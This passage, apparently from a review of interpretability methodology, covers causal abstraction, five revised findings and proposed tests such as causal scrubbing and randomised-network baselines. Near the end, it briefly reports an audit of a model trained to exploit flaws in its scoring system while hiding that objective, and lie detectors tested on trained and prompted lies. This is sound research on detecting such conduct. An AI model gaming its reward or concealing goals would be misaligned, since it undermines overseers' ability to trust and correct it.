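The second and third assumptions make this possible. Because every input produces a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activation and calculate the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the same output as the algorithm. The map then carries out the algorithm, while the network only supplies the input and converts an activation into an output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

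A perfect map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so the researchers also trained maps, using small invertible neural networks. They used a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task, with one variable that records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. In untrained Pythia models of four sizes, the maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. The two smallest models cannot do the task even after training, but maps also matched the algorithm to these trained models, though less accurately. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they don't satisfy its fifth assumption, but the experiments show that a map can supply an ability the network lacks.

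Powerful maps can also hide real differences between layers. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to take two pairs of vectors and decide whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the comparisons within each pair were much harder to find in the last layer than in the earlier ones, but with nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer and so no longer suggested where the computation took place.

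The theorem covers any algorithm, but in practice the maps did not fit every algorithm tested. For one algorithm, which copies the first vector before doing anything else, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear maps were too small for it. The maps for the indirect-object task also failed on test sentences with names absent from training, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the names.

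### Stricter maps and new interventions

The most direct reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, since it then no longer applies. Linear maps also gave far more informative results for the largest Pythia model tested. Eight-layer nonlinear maps had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

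Restricting the search to linear maps also assumes that the network stores features linearly. Like a linear probe, such a search can miss what the network stores along a curve. Sutter and colleagues report that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even linear maps may perform some of the computation credited to the model. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They acknowledge that research on probes faced the same trade-off and never settled it.

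Testing on new interventions avoids some of this difficulty because it assumes nothing about the shape of the representation. Maps that had passed a test with familiar names failed on unseen ones. But new cases are useful only if rival explanations disagree on them. In the two-path network, more ordinary inputs would add nothing, while setting A to 1 when $x=0$ rules out two of the four candidates. Passing such a test doesn't establish that an explanation is unique, because an untested rival might pass it too.

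### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Someone who believes that a network implements one particular algorithm could reply that many of these rivals are only partial descriptions. In the two-path network, "A is enough" and "B is enough" are both true of the same mechanism, which "A or B" describes in full. Drawing on the theory of causal abstraction, Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. This standard would rule out a circuit consisting of A alone, but it would not distinguish between explanations that account for everything and still agree on every permitted intervention.

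If two explanations of a network both predict and control its behaviour, a pragmatist might use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Those formulations agree on every experiment, whereas two circuits may agree only on the prompts researchers tested. In the two-path network, for example, "only A counts" predicts every ordinary output correctly but fails when A is disabled.

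In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object to purely pragmatic interpretability because success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in the intended use. They don't demand a unique explanation for every purpose. The researcher first names the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question, and then checks whether all the remaining explanations give it the same value. If they do, the researcher can answer the question without choosing between them.

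How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the use. By their account, a yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation that keeps the two classes linearly separable. Steering may need the right subspace but not the individual directions within it, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires those directions. Needing less from an explanation doesn't make the full explanation identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that dropping questions can increase but not reduce the number of explanations that answer all the remaining ones perfectly.

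### When a causal conclusion transfers

Joshi and colleagues then ask when a result measured on one set of prompts should hold on another, using the idea of transportability from causal inference. Suppose that deleting a head lowers the logit difference by 3 on prompts that mention the subject first and has no effect on the rest. If 80% of the test prompts mention the subject first, the average drop is 2.4. If only 20% of prompts do in later use, the average drop is 0.6. A researcher who knows the effect on each kind of prompt can predict the new average from the new mixture. The prediction fails if the effect on either kind changes or a new kind of prompt appears.

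Similar conditions apply to learned features. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. A theorem guarantees that it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale, if they vary separately often enough. If every change in sentiment in the data comes with a change in topic, the method cannot separate the two. A feature labelled "sentiment" might then fail on a familiar topic with the opposite sentiment. Before relying on the feature, a researcher can check whether the data meet the theorem's assumption. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers should state such assumptions.

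Joshi and colleagues also sort claims by the evidence they need. Whether an activation predicts a refusal is a question about association, and whether changing the activation changes the refusal rate is a question about intervention. Whether a particular harmful answer would have been a refusal if the activation had been different is a counterfactual question. Evidence for one type of claim does not by itself support a claim of the next type. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They judged claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which not every author means causally, so some of the claims they counted may not be overstated.

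The claim that counterfactuals are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision seems too pessimistic. A researcher can run the same prompt twice with the same random seed and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. This answers the counterfactual question for that activation, as long as the researcher states what else stays fixed, such as the attention patterns. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. To find out how a model would have answered if it had not represented the user as an expert, the researcher must first know which activations hold that representation, and several sets may fit equally well.

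The conditions for transfer are also hard to verify in a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the kinds of prompt that matter. Joshi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their framework can predict failures.

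## Published findings that were later revised

Several well-known interpretability findings were revised in different ways after other researchers re-examined them. A refutation shows that a claim was false even for the networks it described. A narrowing shows that a claim is true in fewer cases than people had thought. A reinterpretation keeps the original measurements but explains the mechanism differently. The five cases below include all three kinds of revision, sometimes in a single case.

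### Combining permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and must output $ab$, the result of applying $b$ and then $a$.

Mathematicians can assign each permutation a matrix $\rho$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining permutations, $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

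$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c=ab$, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity.

In their main network, scores from two such sets of matrices, one four-dimensional and one one-dimensional, explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The hidden neurons also contained the product $\rho(ab)$. Removing its four-dimensional part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 expected from guessing. But the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the relevant neurons. Most of the remaining variance reflected $a$ or $b$ separately.

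Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values. For example, a neuron's input from $b$ might depend only on where $b$ sends object 1. The set of all permutations that send object 1 to place 3 is an example of a coset.

A neuron can use cosets to test whether object 1 ends up in place 5. It assigns the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Its input from $a$ is the value of the place whose contents $a$ moves to place 5, and its input from $b$ is minus the value of the place where $b$ puts object 1. The inputs cancel exactly when these places are the same, in which case $ab$ puts object 1 in place 5. A positive sum activates the neuron, which rules out that outcome. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers negative sums.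 Neurons for all 25 pairs of object and place are enough to identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both inputs left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron detect both positive and negative sums, lowered the loss. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional case, where it only means multiplying 1s and −1s.

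Their account also explains why the logits had looked like evidence that the network multiplies matrices. For the four-dimensional matrices, the trace is one less than the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place. A network that counts matching placements therefore ranks the answers exactly as a network that multiplies these matrices would.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described single neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Their own account uses a small set of vectors, $B$, that the matrices only rearrange. For the four-dimensional matrices, these are five evenly spaced vectors. The score for an answer $c$ is

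$$-\sum_{u,v\in B} u^\top \rho(a^{-1}c\,b^{-1})\,v\;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[w^\top(u-v)\big],$$

where $w$ is a fixed direction. If $c=ab$, the matrix in the middle is the identity. Terms with $u=v$ are then zero because of the ReLU, and any two different vectors in this set have a negative product, so no term lowers the score. A wrong answer moves some vectors onto others, which produces terms that do lower it.

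Chughtai and colleagues had left open why their networks learned one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size. This account also explains that difference. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the first set of matrices and 10 for the second, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

Wu and colleagues then used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. They built an idealised network from the explanation and calculated how far the right answer's score exceeds the others on each input, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the first number is larger than the second, the real network must be right.

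| Basis of the guarantee | Average accuracy guaranteed, 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network on every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantees average 50.4% because they are near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. Many of the rest differed from their account in ways they could identify, such as using a $w$ that varied between terms.

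The 0% for cosets is weak evidence against that explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof takes judgement, and the judgement here may have been too pessimistic. Repeating Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true was more damaging. The results went in the same direction as before, so the interventions had not distinguished the coset explanation from its rivals.

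This case combines reinterpretation with a partial refutation. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had the neuron properties that both earlier teams reported, but neither team had the complete explanation it claimed. Wu and colleagues discovered this when they tried to prove something from each explanation and could not. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, attribute the conflict to differences in method that made the two earlier studies incomparable. That seems wrong, since the second team copied the first team's setup and Wu and colleagues compared the two explanations directly.

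Later theory supports the combined account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives a solution for longer sequences and reaches a condition that it calls essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' main claim, but it does not retest the original networks.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. They concluded that it places each number on a circle and adds the angles, using identities such as

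$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. For each of five frequencies, the network gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. It adds up the five scores for each answer.

These five terms explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with them lowered the loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

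Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and found another, which they called the Pizza. They trained networks on a 59-hour version of the task and, in some of them, replaced the attention weights with constants. Without learned attention, a network can't easily multiply the cosines and sines. It can still average the two points on the circle and work out the answer from the direction of the midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and doubling 3 gives 6. The method fails for opposite hours such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

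The Pizza's scores are therefore weaker when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle:

$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits for each of three circles in a network with constant attention, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This is a reason for caution, since the Clock formula seems to do fairly well on a network that does not use it. Nanda and colleagues' 95% was higher, but they had no Pizza formula to compare it with.

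Zhong and colleagues also measured how similarly the logits respond to small changes in the two numbers' embeddings. The similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in one with ordinary attention, as expected for Pizza and Clock respectively. As attention strength increased, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles.

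At this stage the original claim had been narrowed but not refuted, because networks with ordinary attention still seemed to use the Clock. Zhong and colleagues found these limits by changing the architecture and training many networks instead of studying one closely.

Two later studies tried to unify the results. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and the network combines the sets. The number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours, as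 the paper's theory predicts.

McCracken and colleagues describe a method more general than either the Clock or the Pizza. They allow that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could both carry it out, so their account doesn't settle which one a network uses. But they found that neurons in the first layer mostly respond to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, whereas Nanda and colleagues had described products of such waves.

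Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and looked at each group's inputs together. These inputs would lie on a circle if attention had already added the angles, but would fill a disc if the network had only added the two points. They filled a disc in both of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance.

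Hundreds of newly trained networks showed much the same pattern. Networks with constant attention and those with learned attention had very similar distributions of where neurons were most active, about 0.02 apart on a standard measure. Networks with constant attention and simple networks without attention were about 0.10 apart. Even the smaller difference was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that attention doesn't do the multiplication that the Clock requires. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly compare the inputs to the neurons, whereas Zhong and colleagues mainly compared gradients and logits. The two kinds of network could have similar neuron inputs and still differ later in the computation.

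None of these studies overturned the circles, the handful of frequencies or the general form of the output, but researchers have not settled on the new interpretation of how the network combines the two angles. In October 2026, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still described the Clock as the mechanism in Nanda and colleagues' network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network during training, and that the random starting weights determine which one wins.

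### Where a fact is stored

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to a sentence's subject and then restores clean activations. Across roughly 1,200 facts, restoring activations in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a large effect, and restoring MLP blocks there had a larger effect than restoring attention.

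They then built ROME, the fact-editing method discussed earlier. On average, its edits worked best in roughly the area that tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether the match also held for individual facts. They traced each fact in another model, GPT-J, and edited it at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and that is the best place to change it, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. They found almost no such relationship. The choice of layer explained most of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result explained at most about three percentage points more. That maximum came from a modified editing task that resembled tracing, in which the edit had to restore the original answer despite noise added to the subject.

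Hase and colleagues refuted the inference that tracing shows where to edit, but not the tracing measurements or ROME's usefulness as an editor. Tracing tests whether an activation carries enough information to restore an answer, while editing tests whether changing weights can override that answer, which can work even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. The error had gone unnoticed because the two methods agreed on average. Separately, Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with word replacement weakened the tracing evidence.

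### Black and white, or mine and yours

Also in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in Othello, a board game with black and white discs. The network was never shown a board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, probes with a hidden layer were wrong 26.2% of the time. The trained network seemed to store the board nonlinearly.

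In 2023 Neel Nanda, and later Nanda with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, relabeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers. The labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players and the same rules apply to each.

A short calculation shows why the original labels failed. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. A disc is black exactly when $mt=1$. The four combinations of $m$ and $t$ form the corners of a square, with the two black cases at opposite corners. No straight line can separate these two corners from the other two (see the earlier count of labellings). A linear probe for colour can therefore fail even if the network stores both $m$ and $t$ linearly.

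This is mainly a reinterpretation, because the measurements were correct and only the conclusion that reading the board requires a nonlinear probe was wrong. Li and colleagues had also changed the board state inside the network and found that its predicted moves changed to match. That finding still holds, and Nanda and his co-authors obtained similar effects by adding or subtracting the new directions. The case is a reason for caution about negative probe results, since a linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

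### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads, which complete repeated patterns, might account for most of it. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. Changing the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily also changed when the improvement happened.

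Olsson and colleagues found that deleting induction heads from small models without MLP blocks greatly reduced in-context learning. They noted that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational, but many later summaries omitted this qualification.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. The output of function-vector heads represents the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Deleting these heads hurt the models' ability to perform new tasks from a few examples much more than deleting induction heads did, especially in larger models. Some heads score highly on measures of both types, so an earlier study that deleted "induction heads" could have been deleting function-vector heads as well. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the overlapping heads,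 deleting the remaining induction heads had little effect.

This narrows the original claim, because the two studies measured different abilities. A model can often predict later tokens better just by copying something that appeared earlier, which induction heads do well. Working out a task from examples can require more. Induction heads may also matter during training, since many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found the problem by testing the two explanations against each other and separating the heads that fitted both.

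### Why these cases give no error rate

The list could also include the reassessment of polysemantic neurons, the objections to contrast-consistent search, and the dispute over subspace illusions, but it still wouldn't show how often interpretability findings are wrong.

The number of revised findings doesn't establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many findings researchers have rechecked, partly because a successful check is less likely to become a paper. Ten revisions among 1,000 published findings would imply an error rate of about 1% if researchers had carefully rechecked them all, but if they had rechecked only 20, half of those would have failed. That 50% might not apply to the other 980, because researchers tend to recheck findings that are famous, easy to test or already under suspicion. All five cases concern influential claims, and four concern models small enough to retrain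 or easy to download.

Lan and colleagues report that many critiques, replications and negative results are scattered across blog posts, social media, chat servers and private correspondence, where they are easily lost. Someone counting only published revisions would miss errors that a few specialists already know about, as well as successful replications.

The count also depends on what qualifies as an error. The permutation studies could count as one mistaken claim, two incomplete ones or none, since both sets of observations still hold. A revision can also be wrong. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about the Clock, Zhong and colleagues were partly wrong to divide networks into two types.

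More systematic replication has begun. Second Look Research, which Lan and colleagues mention, aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by running it, and its replication tasks include the indirect-object circuit, copy suppression, function vectors and modular addition. Such work can show which results other people can reproduce, but reproducing a result doesn't establish its interpretation, as the Othello case shows. Well-known results are also not a random sample, so to estimate an error rate, researchers would have to draw findings at random, decide in advance what would count as a failure, and report every outcome.

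## Proposed tests and reporting standards

Besides replication, researchers have proposed testing the explanation itself, trying the method on networks where the right answer is known, and stating the assumptions behind their conclusions.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect-object circuit by three criteria, including faithfulness. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $F(M)$ that of the full model. The circuit is faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. This test can't detect redundancy. In the two-path network described earlier, each path alone is perfectly faithful, so a researcher who reports only one misses half the mechanism.

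Completeness catches this. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the researcher removes $K$ from both the circuit and the model and checks that

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small. In the example, if $K$ is the whole reported circuit, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works through the other path.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. The circuit passed the test on random subsets and whole classes of heads, where the gaps were small. It failed the hardest version, a greedy search that built a subset one head at a time to widen the gap. This search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

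Minimality checks for unnecessary parts. For each component $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. Removing $K$ first gives backup heads a chance to show their importance. Every head passed, but the bar was low: the smallest effects were about 1% of the full logit difference, and the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head.

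### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests with fixed thresholds. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's. If they aren't, some information about the task lies outside the circuit.
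- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should change the score more than removing most randomly added connections, which are presumably useless. The threshold was 90% of them.

Researchers applied these tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four previously found in trained models. The latter include the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function, and the greater-than circuit, which completes a date range with a later year.

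| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so the failures don't mean that the circuits are arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit without much loss of faithfulness.

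Passing the equivalence and independence tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes whenever the researcher finds no significant evidence against it. This can easily happen with too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a bad circuit. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's outputs and the model's. If the model's logit difference is always 4, a circuit that always gives 3.9 fails, while one that gives 8 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest passes.

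The two versions of minimality also treat backup heads differently. Shi and colleagues removed each connection from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup head may do very little. This may partly explain why the indirect-object circuit failed their test after passing the earlier one.

### Causal scrubbing

All these tests ask whether the right components are in the circuit. They don't check what each component is supposed to compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published by an AI safety organisation in 2022, describes a method that does:

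1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of properties, such as "the first number is greater than 3", and matches each property to a part of the network.
2. The researcher picks a random input and starts at the network's output.
3. For each important part that feeds into the current one, the researcher picks another random input on which the property has the same value.
4. For the parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, the researcher takes activations from any random input.
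5. The researcher repeats this back to the network's inputs, then runs the network with the resulting mixture of activations. Averaging over many runs gives the scrubbed loss.

Suppose the network receives the numbers (5, 6, 7), and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3. The researcher can replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. If the hypothesis is right, such replacements should not make the network perform worse.

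An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines the score as the share of the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers to different inputs. The score can be negative or exceed 100%.

The appendix also explains why the method uses activations from other inputs instead of zeros. A model trained with dropout could have a spare component that takes over whenever the main one outputs zero. Zeroing the main component would activate the spare, making the main one look useless. A random activation from another input wouldn't activate the spare, so the model would perform worse, revealing the main component's role.

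Redwood Research tested a hypothesis about how a small transformer checks whether parentheses are balanced. It named three heads that pass information to the output and described how each obtained that information. Versions that specified only some of these details recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, and the full version recovered 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

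The method also showed that the standard account of induction heads was incomplete. In a two-layer model, that account recovered only 35%. It recovered 86% after the researchers revised it to allow for, among other things, the head matching three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Causal scrubbing still can't show which of two properties a component computes if the two always occur together in the data. It can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out components working against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Scrubbing replaces their outputs with ones from unrelated inputs, so they reduce the model's performance less, and this improvement can hide what the hypothesis is missing.

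It is also unclear what counts as a good score. A few months after publication, one of the researchers commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A later review by a team member still called the metric the most reasonable available, but said that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy model. The reviewer recommended judging methods by their performance on practical tasks instead.

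### The same analysis on a randomised network

Researchers can also check a method by running it on a network that has learned nothing, as neuroscientists did when they ran their analysis on a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such a test on BERT with random weights, using activations averaged over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple tests, several activation patterns correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

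A correction would probably remove those correlations, but it wouldn't explain the probe's success. As with the sparse autoencoders trained on random networks, the activations probably still carry information about the words in a sentence, so the probe could identify a bad review from a word like "awful".

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network and compute

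$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 randomised copies match the trained network, $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04. The heat-map test with randomised weights uses the same idea, and control tasks for probes randomise the labels instead of the network.

The paper tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised copies for each:

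| Task | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Every layer far better than guessing | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Accuracy highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better, by much less |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160M | Embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance | Final layers clearly better |

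These results show that a probe could do about as well without anything BERT's other layers had learned, but not that those layers lack information about sentiment or parts of speech. In the coordinates task, the randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, and their last layer still explained about 38% of the variance. Because both networks had the same embeddings, the comparison measured only what the later layers added. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, it would also have measured what the trained embeddings contributed.

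A control has to suit the method. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a control. This would not affect an ordinary linear probe, because a probe trained on the rotated activations can learn the rotated direction. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons.

Some dead-salmon artifacts can remain even when the comparison networks are fully randomised, because a test at the 5% level still gives false positives up to one time in twenty. The paper's claim that none can remain is therefore too strong. A researcher who tests 12 layers also needs to correct for multiple testing. The simplest correction requires a $p$ of about 0.0042 or less for each layer, which takes at least 239 randomised copies. A finding that passes may still concern information the network never uses, and two incompatible explanations can both pass.

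### Networks with known answers

Researchers can also build networks that contain a known mechanism and see whether a method finds it. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. Shi and colleagues applied their strict tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr. Both circuits passed every test, which is some evidence that the tests don't reject correct circuits.

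Unlike in trained networks, however, features in compiled networks usually have separate directions, so a method may succeed only because nothing is in superposition. The correct answer can also depend on the value used to replace an activation, as it did in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer.

InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, makes the networks more realistic by training them. The training rewards a network when its parts respond to activation swaps as the chosen program predicts, and penalizes any effect the other parts have on the output. The weights look more like those of an ordinary model, and one network performs a version of the indirect-object task. But this penalty also removes most of the redundancy that makes GPT-2's circuit for that task hard to find.

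Barez and colleagues list the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) among the field's tests of causal claims. Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues released it in 2025 to compare methods for finding circuits and for locating variables, such as the order of two names. Distributed alignment search was best at locating variables, while sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the model's ordinary coordinates. MIB mostly uses natural language models, whose true mechanisms nobody knows, so its scores rely on faithfulness and the results of activation swaps and share the weaknesses of those measures. In the earlier planted-pathway benchmark, for example, distributed alignment search often succeeded through the wrong pathway.

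In an audit, researchers plant a behaviour, rather than a circuit, in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find its hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their success cannot be credited to interpretability alone.

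Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Julian Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces in its activations even on unrelated text, and that these traces often reveal the topic. Mixing other text into the training data weakened the traces. Results may not even carry over from one kind of planted behaviour to another. For example, the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on lies the model was trained to tell than on lies it was prompted to tell.

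When an interpretability method is tested on a network whose mechanism is already known, failure is more informative than success. A method that can't find the mechanism in a tidy network is unlikely to be reliable in a messy one, but success in the tidy network doesn't show that the method will work in the messy one. When a circuit found in a trained model fails a test that compiled circuits pass, the circuit may be wrong, or the model may not contain a separate, minimal circuit for the task.

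### Stating assumptions and reviewing in public

Lin and Liu want papers to explain why their evidence supports a causal claim, as economists are expected to do. They propose five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy for identifying that cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
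4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu audited 30 interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. But the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, which would hardly reveal such a section. Their smaller audit of ten papers is better evidence because it also covered the main text. None of the ten had a dedicated section, although six discussed their assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose these ten papers deliberately and used a single coder, so they don't present the result as an estimate for the whole field.

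Lin and Liu use the indirect-object paper as a worked example. The paper's causal claim assumes that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate other pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu criticise the paper for not engaging with Makelov and colleagues' concern about other pathways, but that concern appeared a year later. Wang and colleagues had tested the assumption that the circuit was complete and published the greedy search that contradicted it, though a numbered section might have made that failure easier to find.

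A disclosure rule is most useful when a paper measures one thing and claims another. It doesn't help with a false assumption that nobody has thought to question. Lan and colleagues propose continuous public review, which would let others add such objections later. It would have three parts:

- a shared platform for replications, negative results, criticisms and partial findings, which people could update at any time
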